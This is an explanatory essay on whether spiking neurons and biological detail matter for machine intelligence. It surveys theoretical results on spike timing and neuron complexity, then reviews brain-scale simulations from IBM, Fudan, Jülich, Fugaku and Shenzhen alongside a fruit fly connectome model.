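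The company has in mind extreme versions of the "mixture of experts", a conventional network divided into many sub-networks, only a few of which work on any given input. Xu Owen He, an adviser to the company who formerly worked at Google DeepMind, developed a version with more than a million tiny experts. GPUs handle this kind of model as badly as they handle scattered spikes, and a chip made to deliver such spikes suits it much better. If this succeeds, the models will resemble the brain in leaving most of the network switched off, but they will not use spikes.

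After TrueNorth, IBM built NorthPole, a chip that keeps memory beside the processors but runs conventional neural networks without spikes.

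## Why might spikes and biological detail matter for intelligence?

Builders who hope that spiking machines will lead to general intelligence rely on the machines' resemblance to the brain, so they need to know which features of the brain to copy. The usual candidates are spike timing, low energy use, the complexity of single neurons and the differences between neurons. The evidence is stronger for some of these than for others, and some of the best evidence favours features that have little to do with spikes.

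### What spike times can carry

The number that a conventional unit passes on corresponds to a biological neuron's average firing rate, which leaves out the timing of individual spikes. If a neuron fires at most once in a 20-millisecond window, counting spikes distinguishes only two cases and gives up to 1 bit of information. Timing the spike to the nearest millisecond distinguishes 21 cases (20 possible times, plus no spike) and gives up to 4.4 bits.

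Maass (1997) argued in *Networks of Spiking Neurons* that averaged firing rates are too slow for some of what the cortex does, which suggests that brains use the extra information. People can classify a visual pattern in about 100 milliseconds, although the signal passes through at least 10 synaptic stages between the eye and the temporal lobe. These neurons usually fire fewer than 100 times per second, so sampling one neuron's rate takes at least 20 to 30 milliseconds. Doing this at each of ten stages would take 200 to 300 milliseconds.

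This argument works against rates averaged over time in a single neuron, but a brain can also average over many neurons. If 100 neurons carry the same signal and each fires 50 times per second, together they produce about 50 spikes in 10 milliseconds, which is enough to estimate their firing rate to within about 15%. A rate code can therefore be fast, but it then needs many neurons to represent one number.

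Maass's main result is also about how many neurons a task needs. The task is to decide whether any two of n numbers are equal. The answer must be 1 if two are equal and 0 if every pair differs by at least 1; otherwise either answer is acceptable. Each number is encoded as the firing time of one input neuron. A single spiking neuron can solve the task if its threshold is too high for one incoming pulse but low enough for two simultaneous ones. Pulses from equal numbers arrive together and add up, so the neuron fires. When the numbers differ by 1 or more, one pulse has largely faded before the next arrives, so the neuron doesn't fire.

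Maass proved that a conventional network of sigmoidal units, whose activation function is a smooth S-shaped curve, needs at least (n − 4)/2 − 1 hidden units for the same job. (Hidden units are those between the input and the output.) The proof goes roughly as follows:

1. Fix all the inputs except one. The network now reports whether the remaining number is on a list of n − 1 numbers.
2. Changing the list changes which numbers get the answer 1. By choosing suitable lists, one can make the network label any n − 1 numbers in every possible way.
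3. In a network with k units, these changes amount to adjusting at most k + 1 parameters.
4. The mathematician Eduardo Sontag had shown that a network able to label every set of d numbers in all possible ways needs at least (d − 1)/2 adjustable parameters. With d = n − 1, this gives k ≥ (n − 4)/2, and one of the k units is the output.

Real cortical neurons need more than two input spikes to fire, so Maass also analysed a version in which the neuron responds when two blocks of three neighbouring synapses all receive pulses at once. For a neuron with 10,000 synapses, a sigmoidal network that computes the same function needs at least 1,663 hidden units. Conversely, Maass showed that a small spiking network can compute anything that a small sigmoidal network can. Spiking networks are therefore at least as powerful as conventional ones when compared by number of units, and much more powerful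 on some problems.

The comparison favours the spiking neuron because the numbers arrive as times, the form a coincidence detector needs. An ordinary computer solves the problem easily by sorting the list and comparing neighbours. The theorem is also only about the number of units, not the time or energy they need.

What a spiking network can compute also depends on the shape of its pulses, which a neuron count doesn't capture. If each incoming spike raises the voltage in a rectangular step, no network of such neurons, however large, can check whether x₁ + x₂ = x₃ for arbitrary real numbers. Three simple threshold units can do it, and so can spiking neurons whose pulses rise gradually.

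Maass proved that a neuron with suitable settings can compute these functions, but left open how a neuron might learn the settings. Maass and Schmitt (1999), in *On the complexity of learning for spiking neurons with temporal coding*, studied networks that adjust their delays, the times pulses take to cross each connection. They found that a network with k adjustable delays can compute a much richer class of functions than a threshold network with k adjustable weights. This richness also has a drawback, since a learner with more functions to choose from generally needs more examples to pick the right one.

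Learning synaptic delays may take a great deal of computing time. *On the Complexity of Training a Single Perceptron with Programmable Synaptic Delays* proves that finding delays to fit a set of examples is NP-hard, even for one simplified neuron, so no known method is fast in every case. But *Training a Single Sigmoidal Neuron Is Hard* (Síma, 2002) proves a similar result for one conventional unit, and engineers routinely train networks with billions of weights. Worst-case proofs are therefore a poor guide to which kind of network learns better in practice.

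### Energy and silence

The human brain runs on roughly 20 watts, the figure Hoeijmakers (2026) uses to introduce the field in *Neuromorphic Computing*. Over a day, that is about 410 kilocalories, or a fifth of a typical diet. Darwin Monkey uses 2,000 watts for 2 billion neurons, about 4,000 times as much power per neuron as the brain.

Most neurons are silent at any given moment. A spike uses a lot of energy, because the cell must afterwards pump ions back across its membrane. The neuroscientist Peter Lennie estimated in 2003 that this energy demand limits the share of cortical neurons that can be substantially active at the same time, possibly to less than 1%. If the average neuron fires twice per second, only one in 500 fires in any given millisecond.

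The connection between energy efficiency and intelligence is indirect. Cheaper computation would let a builder run larger systems for the same money, which is a hardware advance. A more ambitious idea is that scarce energy forced brains to find compact ways of representing the world, which then helped them generalize. That might be true, but we can't test it just by knowing that the brain runs on about 20 watts.

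Low energy use doesn't point specifically to spikes either. The Dresden group's threshold units and the mixture-of-experts models that Sparxity has in mind also leave most of a network idle, but both send ordinary numbers rather than spikes. Keeping memory close to the processors also saves a lot of energy, as Oliver Rhodes told Scallan, but IBM's NorthPole shows that conventional networks can benefit from this too.

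A brain can also save energy by doing more computation inside each neuron before it sends a signal. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* compares layers of point neurons with layers of neurons that have several active dendrites, each of which transforms its own inputs. Both layers have the same number of weights. For example, eight point neurons with eight inputs each use 64 weights. Four neurons with four dendrites each, and four inputs per dendrite, also use 64, but they send only four outputs instead of eight. In general, K dendrites per neuron reduce the number of outputs by a factor of √K. These are conventional networks with dendrites added, so the saving doesn't depend on spikes.

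### How much one neuron computes

In a point neuron model, dendrites are wires that add up their inputs. To find out how much this leaves out, Beniaguev, Segev and London trained conventional deep networks to imitate a neuron (*Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, 2020). They used the size of the network that succeeded to measure the neuron's complexity.

The first test used a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron with 100 synapses. Given the previous 80 milliseconds of input, a network with one hidden unit predicted the neuron's spikes almost perfectly. The unit's learned weights followed the exponential leak of the neuron's membrane.

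Beniaguev and colleagues trained networks to predict, for each millisecond, whether a simulated neuron would fire. The simulation models in detail a layer 5 pyramidal cell, a large neuron of the cortex, and is based on one from a rat. It divides the dendrites into hundreds of segments, each with its own voltage, ion channels and synapses. To get training data, they sent random spikes into the simulation and recorded its output.

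Ordinary fully connected networks failed, but a temporal convolutional network with seven layers of 128 units succeeded. This type of network applies the same filters at every moment of the recent input. Given one millisecond in which the cell fired and one in which it did not, the network would rank the first as more likely to contain a spike 99.1% of the time. *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), the peer-reviewed version of the study, gives the required depth as five to eight layers. *In the Spotlight*, a summary from the researchers' own institute, ELSC, equates one cortical neuron to around 600 to 900 conventional point neurons.

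Most of the depth came from NMDA receptors, which sit at excitatory synapses and let much current through only if the voltage around them is already raised. Their current also lasts for tens of milliseconds. An input spike therefore has more effect if neighbouring synapses on the same branch have just been active, and the branch can respond to particular combinations of inputs. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed the NMDA receptors and left only the faster AMPA type for excitation, a network with one hidden layer of 128 units predicted the cell's spikes equally well.

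They also modelled a single dendritic branch with nine NMDA synapses and found that four hidden units were enough to imitate it. One of the four responded most strongly when inputs arrived in sequence from the tip of the branch toward the cell body. A point neuron with equal weights and no delays responds the same way to that sequence and its reverse.

Beniaguev and colleagues warned that their networks set only an upper limit on the neuron's complexity, because a smaller network might exist. Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues described a smaller one in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (2023). Their unit has a set of slowly fading internal values and a small network that combines the inputs and then updates those values. It imitated the same simulated cell with about 8,000 adjustable parameters, compared with about 10 million in the earlier convolutional network.

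The seven layers were therefore partly a result of using the wrong kind of network, and the popular summary that "one neuron is a deep network" is an overstatement. But the cell is still much more complex than a point neuron. The new unit needed 10 to 20 internal values to match it well, while a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron has just one.

A device can also be hard to imitate even if it computes nothing useful. The simulated cell received random input and had no task, and ELSC leaves open how much of this capacity the brain uses. Beniaguev and colleagues also point out that, in their picture, learning can change only the input synapses, while the deeper layers represent the cell's fixed biophysics. A brain with 86 billion neurons is therefore not equivalent to 86 billion freely trainable deep networks.

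Human neurons seem to be more complex than rat neurons. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* compares cells from layers 2 and 3 of the cortex in both species. Networks with 128 units per layer imitated the human cell less accurately than the rat cell at every depth tried. The paper attributes the difference to the human cell's larger dendritic tree and the steeper response of its NMDA receptors. This comparison can't show that dendrites are responsible for human intelligence, because humans and rats differ in so many other ways.

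Training networks of complex units on real tasks is a better test. In *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons*, Spieler, Martius and Levina (2026) compared networks with the same total number of parameters, ranging from many simpler units to fewer, more complex ones. One task was to add two spoken digits, presented as patterns of spikes. The other was to predict the next character of Wikipedia text.

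On both tasks, networks with units of intermediate complexity did better than those with many very simple units or a few very complex ones. On the text task, the best network tested had 512 units with 15 internal values each. With four times the budget, the best had 1,024 units with 25 values each.

This is the most direct evidence that richer neurons are worth the added complexity, although it comes from one family of units and from networks that are small compared with language models. The units normally pass on continuous numbers. When the researchers made them spike on the digit task, performance depended even more on choosing the right complexity, so units that are too simple may reduce performance more in a spiking machine.

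Modelling ion channels may also help, even without dendrites. In *BrainFuse*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained networks of Hodgkin–Huxley neurons, which model the channels that produce a spike instead of adding the spike by rule. On image, speech and other recognition tasks, these networks generally did at least as well as networks of leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, and they lost less accuracy when the researchers added noise to the input. Training took about 1.3 to 1.6 times as long.

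### Neurons that differ from one another

Neurons in a real brain vary even within one type, while many artificial spiking networks give all their neurons the same settings, such as the time constant τ, which determines how fast the voltage leaks away. With a τ of 10 milliseconds, less than 1% of an input's effect remains after 50 milliseconds. With a τ of 100 milliseconds, 61% remains. A network that has to recognize speech could use fast neurons to separate sounds that follow closely on one another and slow neurons to connect the beginning of a word with its end.

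In 2021, *Neural heterogeneity promotes robust learning* tested this idea by training spiking networks on several classification tasks, with either one time constant for all neurons or a mixture. Mixed networks did better overall, with the largest gain on tasks whose input had a rich structure in time. They also tolerated badly chosen training settings better, and they performed as well as uniform networks that had about ten times as many neurons.

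When the training procedure adjusted the time constants along with the weights, it produced many short ones and a tail of long ones, roughly matching measurements from real neurons. Varying the time constants adds only 1,000 parameters to the million weights in a network of 1,000 fully interconnected neurons.

The study compared spiking networks only with each other, so it doesn't show that spiking networks outperform conventional ones. Spieler and colleagues noted in 2023 that designers of conventional networks for long sequences were also moving toward explicit timescales. Variety in time constants looks like a good idea that isn't exclusive to spiking networks.

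Other kinds of variety among neurons may bring further gains. *Neural heterogeneity as a unifying mechanism for efficient learning* lists differences in firing thresholds, reset behaviour and input currents, and describes their interaction as largely unexplored.

### Spikes as a solution to a wiring problem

Sceptics reply that brains use spikes because of what neurons are made of, and that intelligence doesn't need them. An axon leaks current, so a voltage that isn't regenerated shrinks to about 37% of its original size over roughly a millimetre, and often a shorter distance. After 10 millimetres, at most about 0.005% would remain, far too little to stand out from the electrical noise in a cell. A spike avoids this problem because the membrane rebuilds the pulse at full height as it travels, but this means the height of the pulse can no longer carry information.

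A computer doesn't have this problem, because its wires can carry a long number over any distance inside the machine without error. Theoretical Neuroscience Podcast's *On neuromorphic computing* contrasts the millisecond timescale of spikes with AI hardware that often runs at gigahertz clock rates, or billions of steps per second. On this view, an engineer who restricts a chip to all-or-nothing pulses is copying a limitation of biology. Some neuromorphic engineers seem to partly agree, since SpiNNaker2's packets have room for data and Loihi 2 uses graded spikes.

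Neurons that signal without spikes are the best biological evidence for this view. In the retina, the light-sensitive cells and most of the cells they feed signal with smoothly varying voltages over distances of a fraction of a millimetre. Only the last stage, the ganglion cells, relies on spikes to send its output, which travels several centimetres along their axons to the brain. The roundworm *C. elegans* is about a millimetre long and has 302 neurons, most of which seem to work mainly with graded voltages, yet it finds food and learns from experience.

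Graded signals can also carry more information than spikes. In 1996, Rob de Ruyter van Steveninck and Simon Laughlin measured a connection in a blowfly's eye that uses graded signals. It carried more than 1,500 bits per second, about five times the highest rate then known for a spiking neuron.

This evidence makes it unlikely that neural computation in general requires spikes, but it comes from worms and retinas, which don't reason. Distance also can't be the whole explanation for spikes, because many cortical neurons that connect only to close neighbours spike too. Spikes may have gained other uses after they evolved. Barn owls, for example, locate prey by comparing when a sound reaches each ear, and their brains use precisely timed spikes to register differences far shorter than a millisecond.

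Conventional AI systems such as GPT-6 Astra have acquired language, mathematics and the ability to work out unfamiliar environments without using spikes, so these abilities don't require them. The case for spikes and biological detail therefore has to rest on efficiency, or on abilities that conventional systems still lack.

### What brains can still do that AI cannot

In the October 2026 interview with Scallan, Rhodes acknowledged that AI had made big steps forward but said that it still can't do some of what brains do. He wants to look to the brain for ways to solve these remaining problems. The strengths he mentioned include the brain's quick responses, its very low energy use and its ability to combine huge amounts of information from sight, sound, touch and smell at the same time. He also said that it holds memories on very different timescales, from the current conversation to childhood.

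Speed and energy use are matters of efficiency. Conventional models already combine text, images and sound, although a brain combines its senses continuously while it controls a body. Memory is a more promising example, since animals keep learning throughout their lives and retain much of what they learn. But that ability depends on how synapses change, and a spiking network doesn't necessarily have it.

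Rhodes said his field replicates spiking neurons "to harness the additional efficiencies this can bring", and he doesn't treat spikes as the source of intelligence. He also stressed that the brain's wiring and its way of computing evolved together over millions of years. If so, copying one feature onto different hardware may bring little of the benefit. His position is a good reason to keep studying brains, but a weaker reason to expect a large spiking machine to become intelligent.

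### Large machines with simple neurons

Chen and colleagues observe that brain-inspired AI has mostly used simple models such as the leaky integrate-and-fire point neuron. The largest machines reach their neuron counts by making similar simplifications. Some of the arguments from biology still apply to these machines. Maass's theorems concern point neurons, so the advantages of timing don't require dendrites, and a mixture of time constants requires only one number per neuron. But the machines leave out the dendrites and NMDA receptors that made the rat cell so hard to imitate.

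Adding this biological detail would take much more memory and computation. The 8,000 parameters of Spieler's unit take up 16 kilobytes at 2 bytes each, so a SpiNNaker2 core could hold at most eight such neurons in memory instead of about 1,000, and the whole Dresden machine could hold about 43 million instead of 5 billion. Neurons of the same type could save memory by sharing some of these parameters, but each would still need thousands of multiplications per time step instead of a few.

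Chen and colleagues ran a more realistic network, with about 38,000 Hodgkin–Huxley neurons and 100 million synapses, on one neuromorphic chip. Each neuron had about 2,600 synapses on average, roughly 50 times the average for Darwin Monkey at full capacity.

The SpiNNaker machines simulate neurons in software, so their users could choose to have fewer but more complex neurons. The results of Spieler, Martius and Levina suggest that this would often be a good trade. When they quadrupled the budget, the best network had only twice as many neurons, and the rest of the increase went into making each neuron more complex and better connected. The builders of the largest spiking machines, however, have mostly advertised the number of neurons.

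## What happened when brain-sized spiking networks were run?

Since 2005, at least four groups have used conventional computers, not neuromorphic ones, to simulate spiking networks with about as many neurons as a human brain, or more. These networks produced brain-like rhythms and firing rates, but none could perceive, remember or decide anything without much outside help. Some far smaller networks can do more because researchers carefully measured or designed their wiring.

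### The first runs

On 27 October 2005, Eugene Izhikevich of the Neurosciences Institute in San Diego finished simulating one second of activity in a network of 100 billion neurons and almost a quadrillion synapses. *Simulation of Large-Scale Brain Models* reports that this took 50 days on 27 ordinary processors, about 4.3 million times slower than real time. The model represented a sheet of cortex 30 centimetres square and parts of the thalamus, which relays signals to the cortex. It followed the general layered anatomy of mammalian cortex rather than copying any particular brain.

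The network produced alpha and gamma rhythms, which electrodes also record in living brains, and groups of neurons that moved between active and quiet states. One second covers only about ten alpha cycles. According to Acamedia, the run was a benchmark of the resources such models need, and Izhikevich had removed plasticity, the ability of synapses to change, from an earlier, smaller version. TCU 360, a campus newspaper, put the data at more than 10,000 terabytes. Twenty-seven processors could not store that much, so the program recreated the connections from a fixed rule at every time step.

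An IBM group led by the computer scientist Dharmendra Modha then ran simulations on much larger computers, starting with a mouse-sized cortex with 8 million neurons and 6,300 synapses per neuron. In November 2009, Modha's *The Cat is Out of the Bag and BlueMatter* announced a simulation on the scale of a cat's cortex. It had about a billion neurons and 10 trillion synapses and ran on 147,456 processors, according to Scientific American's *IBM Simulates 4.5 percent of the Human Brain* (2011).

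The simulation ran more slowly when the neurons fired more often. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) reports that a run with 1.6 billion neurons, modelled on a cat's visual cortex, was about 643 times slower than real time for each spike per second in the average firing rate. At five spikes per second, simulating one second of activity would therefore take about 54 minutes.

### Markram's objection

In an angry open letter to IBM's chief technology officer, the Lausanne neuroscientist Henry Markram called the cat-scale result a hoax and claimed that it did not even reach the level of an ant's brain, as Popular Science's *Rat Brain Modelers Denounce IBM's Cat Brain Simulation* (2009) reported. Markram led the Blue Brain project, which was simulating a small piece of rat cortex with branching neurons and many kinds of ion channel. He objected that IBM had used point neurons, with no branches, no detailed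 ion channels and "totally trivial synapses", as quoted in The Kurzweil Library's *IBM Cat Brain Simulation Dismissed as 'Hoax' by Rival Scientist* (2009).

Before the announcement, Modha had already conceded that the simulation was "really not as powerful as a cat's brain in terms of function". He also kept correcting journalists who called it a cat brain, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Cat Brain Cliff Notes* (2009). The Gordon Bell Prize, which IBM won for the work, rewards achievements in high-performance computing. The result was impressive by that standard, since the software spread the work so evenly that the processors' loads differed by only 0.3%.

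Scientific American's *When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours?* pointed out at the time that Modha and Markram disagreed more about what counts as a model of a cat's brain than about what IBM had done. Modha matched the number of neurons and synapses, while Markram wanted to match what each neuron does. Later work on pyramidal cells and their dendrites confirmed that a point neuron leaves out a lot, as Markram had argued, but adding the missing detail wouldn't necessarily make a model work like a cat's brain. The neuroscientist Jim Olds told IEEE Spectrum that nobody knew which part of the brain a model has to reproduce to get cognition. It could be the wiring diagram, the neuron, the ion channel or something smaller.

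Markram was also much more ambitious than Modha. He wanted a conscious machine that would talk back and search the internet by itself, "like a Pinocchio". In 2009 he told a lecture audience that a simulated human brain was no more than a decade away, according to Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*.

### More neurons than a human brain

In 2012, Modha's group passed the size of the human brain. The group had written a program called Compass to simulate IBM's TrueNorth chip before the chip existed. In the first large run, 65 billion neurons and 16 trillion synapses ran 388 times slower than real time. The second used almost 1.6 million processor cores at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and had 530 billion neurons, about six times as many as a person. According to Modha (2012), in *1014*, it had 137 trillion synapses and ran 1,542 times slower than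 real time, so one second of activity took about 26 minutes. (The title stands for 10 to the power of 14, the number of synapses that the project's military funders had set as the target.)

Compass divided the network into 77 regions. The strength of the connections between regions was based on a map of long-distance pathways in the macaque brain, and the connections inside each region were random. Each neuron had only about 260 synapses, because a TrueNorth neuron could receive no more than 256 inputs. The researchers drove the network into what they called a self-critical state, roughly a balance in which activity neither dies out nor takes over. Modha said the result was not a biologically realistic simulation of a human brain.

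The same program also ran networks that recognized handwritten characters, classified sounds and steered robots. IBM's researchers had built these networks specifically for those tasks. These abilities did not emerge on their own in the 530-billion-neuron run, and Modha did not suggest that they had.

In 2013, a Japanese and German team used the K computer in Kobe to simulate 1.73 billion neurons and 10.4 trillion synapses. *K computer is unleashed for largest neuronal network simulation ever* (2014) reports that simulating one second of activity took 40 minutes. According to Dice Insights (2013), the connections were random, and the team wanted to test how well a supercomputer could handle such a network and did not expect to discover anything about the brain. One member predicted that exascale computers, which perform a billion billion operations per second, would make it possible to simulate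 the whole brain neuron by neuron, and hoped to have them within a decade.

### The Human Brain Project

Markram's promise became the basis of the Human Brain Project, one of the largest research programmes in Europe. Scientific American's *A Countdown to a Digital Simulation of Every Last Neuron* sets out the project's plan for a complete simulation of the human brain, which it compares to a flight simulator. In 2013 the European Union chose the project as one of its two scientific flagships, with a planned budget of about a billion euros over ten years.

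Many neuroscientists thought the goal was premature. In 2014, hundreds of them signed an open letter that criticized the project's narrow aims and its management and threatened a boycott. After mediation, the project replaced Markram's leadership and shifted toward shared databases, software and computers for brain research. It ended in 2023 without producing the promised simulation.

Tangermann, in *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer*, writes that the project "fell largely flat". That is fair by the standard of its original promise, but the project usefully paid for much of the work on SpiNNaker and BrainScaleS, and created EBRAINS, an online platform where researchers can run one another's brain models. EBRAINS's *Spiking neural networks reach a new level* describes one of these models, which represents each area in one hemisphere of the human cortex by a small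 patch of tissue. It has 3.5 million neurons and 42 billion synapses, or about 12,000 per neuron. A real hemisphere of cortex has roughly 8 billion neurons, more than 2,000 times as many. The model's builders chose realistic density over size, while IBM made the opposite choice for Compass.

### A network fitted to one person's brain scans

A group at Fudan University made the most serious attempt so far to get a network the size of the human brain to do something. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022) describes a network of 86 billion leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses, spread over 14,012 GPUs. The network ran 65 times slower than real time when neurons fired about 7 times per second, and 119 times slower when they fired 30 times per second.

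The wiring came from magnetic resonance scans of one of the researchers. The scans divided the brain into about 24,000 small volumes (voxels). The amount of grey matter in each voxel determined how many neurons it received, and scans that trace nerve fibres determined how likely neurons in different voxels were to connect. The researchers then adjusted synapse strengths, voxel by voxel, until the simulated blood-oxygen signal followed the one recorded from the same person at rest. After this fitting, the two signals had an average correlation of 0.93.

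They also tested the model on a task in which the scanned researcher looked at pictures and rated how pleasant they were. The test worked as follows:

1. The person lay in the scanner and rated 30 pictures on a scale from 0 to 10.
2. The group worked out what input the model's primary visual area would need for its activity to match the person's real activity there. The model never received the pictures themselves.
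3. The group fed this input into the model and let the activity spread. Averaged over the whole brain, the correlation with the real signal was 0.53.
4. A separate statistical model, which had learned to relate the person's real brain activity to the ratings, then predicted the ratings from the simulated activity. These predictions had a correlation of 0.575 with the real ratings.

A correlation of 0.575 means the predictions accounted for about a third of the variation in the ratings. This is evidence that activity spread through the model along somewhat realistic routes. But the person's own brain had already processed each picture before the model received any input, and a formula fitted to that person produced the predicted ratings from the model's activity.

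The number of neurons doesn't seem to have been essential either. Lu and colleagues report that networks of different sizes produced highly consistent scan signals with the same fitted settings. Researchers can therefore fit a smaller network and then enlarge it, but the good fit is not evidence that having 86 billion neurons helps.

### The mouse cortex on Fugaku

In November 2025, American and Japanese researchers announced a simulation of a whole mouse cortex that was much closer to what Markram had wanted. It ran on Japan's Fugaku supercomputer and had about 9 million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 connected brain regions. Each neuron's branches were divided into many compartments, each with its own voltage and ion flows. The Allen Institute in Seattle supplied the measurements of cell types and of the connections between regions.

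The University of Electro-Communications' announcement, *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025), shows the simulated cortex in a resting state and presents the model as a tool for studying diseases such as epilepsy and Alzheimer's, for example by watching how damage spreads. Nobody gave the simulated cortex a task. Tadashi Yamazaki, who led the Japanese side, called the simulation "only the first step."

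This network has 9 million neurons, about a ten-thousandth as many as the Fudan model, yet running it took most of one of the world's fastest supercomputers. The Modha–Markram dispute is therefore still unresolved. Builders can simulate as many neurons as a human brain has if they use point neurons, or a mouse cortex if they use detailed ones, but neither approach has reproduced an animal's behaviour.

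### What Jülich did, and did not do, on JUPITER

Early in 2026, news reports suggested that a spiking network the size of the human cortex would soon run in Europe. Tangermann wrote that researchers at Germany's Jülich Research Centre had shown a month earlier that JUPITER, Europe's first exascale supercomputer, could run a spiking network with 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections, as many as the human cortex has. JUPITER has thousands of GPUs.

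The research behind the reports was more modest. *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025) presents a faster way to build large networks directly in GPU memory. The researchers tested it on Leonardo, an Italian machine, not on JUPITER. Their largest run had 230 million neurons and 2.59 trillion synapses, or about 1% of the cortex's neurons and 3% of its connections. In this test network, each neuron received 11,250 inputs from randomly chosen neurons.

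The computing centre limited how many GPUs one job could use, so Golosio and colleagues estimated how much memory larger networks would need and how long they would take to build. They had four GPUs each build one share of a huge network, as if thousands of other GPUs were building the rest. No spikes passed through this network, because most of it didn't exist. From these estimates and JUPITER's specifications, they concluded that the machine could hold a network as large as the human cortex.

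Researchers at Jülich ran one model based on biological data. It represents a one-square-millimetre patch of each of 32 areas of the macaque cortex involved in vision, and has 4.13 million neurons and 24.2 billion synapses. It ran 15 times slower than real time on 32 GPUs and reproduced the resting activity of lightly anaesthetized monkeys. Jülich also has a plausible plan for a cortex-sized network, but that network is not one of its data-based cortex models.

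No full run on JUPITER seems to have followed in 2026. *Continuous benchmarking* (April 2026), a paper on testing the NEST simulator that Jülich uses, acknowledged access to JEDI, a small development version of JUPITER. NVIDIA's *At ISC, JUPITER Shows What Exascale Science Looks Like* describes one brain project on the full machine, an image-analysis model called CytoNet. It learned the fine structure of brain tissue from 21 post-mortem brains and doesn't simulate spikes.

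### Human size again, in Shenzhen

A Chinese group has run a larger network than the one planned for JUPITER. In September 2026, Feng, Lyu and colleagues reported in *CerebroSim* that they had simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 11.2 million processor cores of the LineShine supercomputer in Shenzhen. As at Fudan, they used brain scans to set the number of neurons in each voxel and the connections between voxels. The main phase took about 49 minutes, but they do not say how long a period of brain activity it simulated, so its speed relative to real time is unknown.

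The network simulated a resting brain in a healthy and an epileptic condition. The researchers plotted the spikes of 5,638 neurons from the part of the cortex that handles touch. Their firing was more irregular and clustered in the epileptic condition than in the healthy one. The researchers acknowledged that the simulation's output still doesn't match real brain scans. They left out learning because biologists don't yet know enough about how synapses change to set the rules for a whole brain.

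Very large spiking networks can now be run on fairly few computers. *A Unified Intermediate Representation and Execution Architecture* (October 2026) described a simulation of 860 million neurons and 860 billion connections on 30 computers. The simulation covered a tenth of a second of activity, and the paper states that such networks are not functional fractions of a human brain.

The table compares the runs with a reported speed.

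| Network | Neurons | Synapses | Times slower than real time | Source of the wiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Izhikevich, 2005 | 100 billion | almost 1,000 trillion | 4.3 million | general anatomy of mammalian cortex |
| IBM cat-scale, 2009 | 1 to 1.6 billion | about 10 trillion | 643 for each spike per second | cat visual cortex |
| IBM Compass, 2012 | 530 billion | 137 trillion | 1,542 | macaque pathways between regions, chance within them |
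| K computer, 2013 | 1.73 billion | 10.4 trillion | 2,400 | random |
| Fudan Digital Brain | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 65 to 119 | one person's brain scans |
| Jülich macaque model | 4.13 million | 24.2 billion | 15 | measurements of 32 visual areas |

### Do large networks differ in kind?

In comments to New Scientist that Tangermann quotes, Markus Diesmann, who leads the Jülich work, gave a reason to continue: "We know now that large networks can do qualitatively different things than small ones." If this is true of their abilities, it is the best argument for building very large spiking machines, but the evidence for it is about their patterns of activity.

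An early Jülich model covered less than a square millimetre of cortex, and its activity never formed the travelling waves that researchers see in living brains. A newer model covers a patch of four by four millimetres, and EBRAINS reports that waves do travel across it. This is a qualitative difference, but size was not the only change. In the newer model, neurons are less likely to be connected the farther apart they are, and a wave needs that sort of spatial layout as well as room to travel.

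The other evidence is mathematical. In 2015, Sacha van Albada, Moritz Helias and Diesmann showed that there is a limit to how far modellers can shrink a network while preserving both the average firing rates and the correlations between neurons. Suppose, for example, that each neuron receives 10,000 inputs from neurons chosen at random. In a network of 100,000 neurons, two neurons share about 1,000 of their inputs on average, so they tend to fire together, whereas in a network of 10 million they share only about 10. A small model can therefore be more synchronized than the tissue it represents.

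This is a good reason to simulate a patch of cortex at its natural density, but a weaker reason to expect something new at 20 billion neurons, because a randomly connected network has already lost almost all of its shared input by the time it reaches 10 million neurons.

An experiment that shrank a network suggests that some brain-like activity hardly depends on size. In *Scaled Hippocampus-inspired Neural Networks on Neuromorphic Memristive Hardware*, Kilgore, Kopsick and colleagues (2026) reduced a model of a rodent memory region in stages, from 89,226 neurons and 250 million synapses to 179 neurons and about 18,000 synapses. The smallest version still had a continuous rhythm, although its neurons fired too often and more in step with one another. The rhythm's survival isn't surprising, because the researchers used an automatic search that rewarded rhythmic activity. Still, since 179 neurons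 can produce such a rhythm, finding one in a network of billions is poor evidence that the network is doing something special.

Thomas Nowotny of the University of Sussex was more sceptical. He told New Scientist that even with simulations the size of a brain, "we can't make simulations of the brain".

### A fly that responds to sugar

In 2009, IEEE Spectrum illustrated how far the field had to go by pointing out that nobody could simulate a fruit fly reacting to a drink of sugar water. Fifteen years later, Philip Shiu and colleagues did something close to that. They modeled each of the roughly 140,000 neurons in the fruit fly connectome as a leaky integrate-and-fire unit. The number of synapses between two neurons set the strength of their connection, and the sending neuron's predicted transmitter determined whether it was excitatory or inhibitory. When the researchers stimulated the untrained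 network's sugar-sensing neurons, activity reached the motor neurons that extend the fly's feeding tube. Experiments on live flies confirmed many of the model's predictions about which neurons take part.

In *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2*, Wang, Theilman and colleagues at Sandia (2025) used the same response to check their simulation of this connectome on Intel's Loihi 2 chips. They drove about 20 sugar-sensing neurons at 150 spikes per second. In the reference simulation, the resulting activity stayed within a few hundred neurons. Because the input was random, individual spikes came at different times in each run, so the team compared each neuron's average firing rate across simulations.

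The model is far from a complete fly. Its neurons are almost identical apart from their wiring, its synapses never change, and it has no hunger and no body. But it turns a stimulus into an appropriate motor signal, and nobody had to infer the input from a real fly's brain activity. None of the human-sized networks has done this, although they have about 600,000 times as many neurons. The fly model can do it because evolution shaped the wiring and scientists then mapped it synapse by synapse.

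### A worm that is still hard to simulate

A wiring diagram doesn't always lead so directly to behaviour. Biologists published the first nearly complete map of the nervous system of the roundworm *C. elegans* in 1986. Wang and colleagues count roughly 6,700 synapses among the worm's 302 neurons, few enough for a phone to simulate. Yet there is still no model that reproduces the worm's full range of behaviour from its wiring alone.

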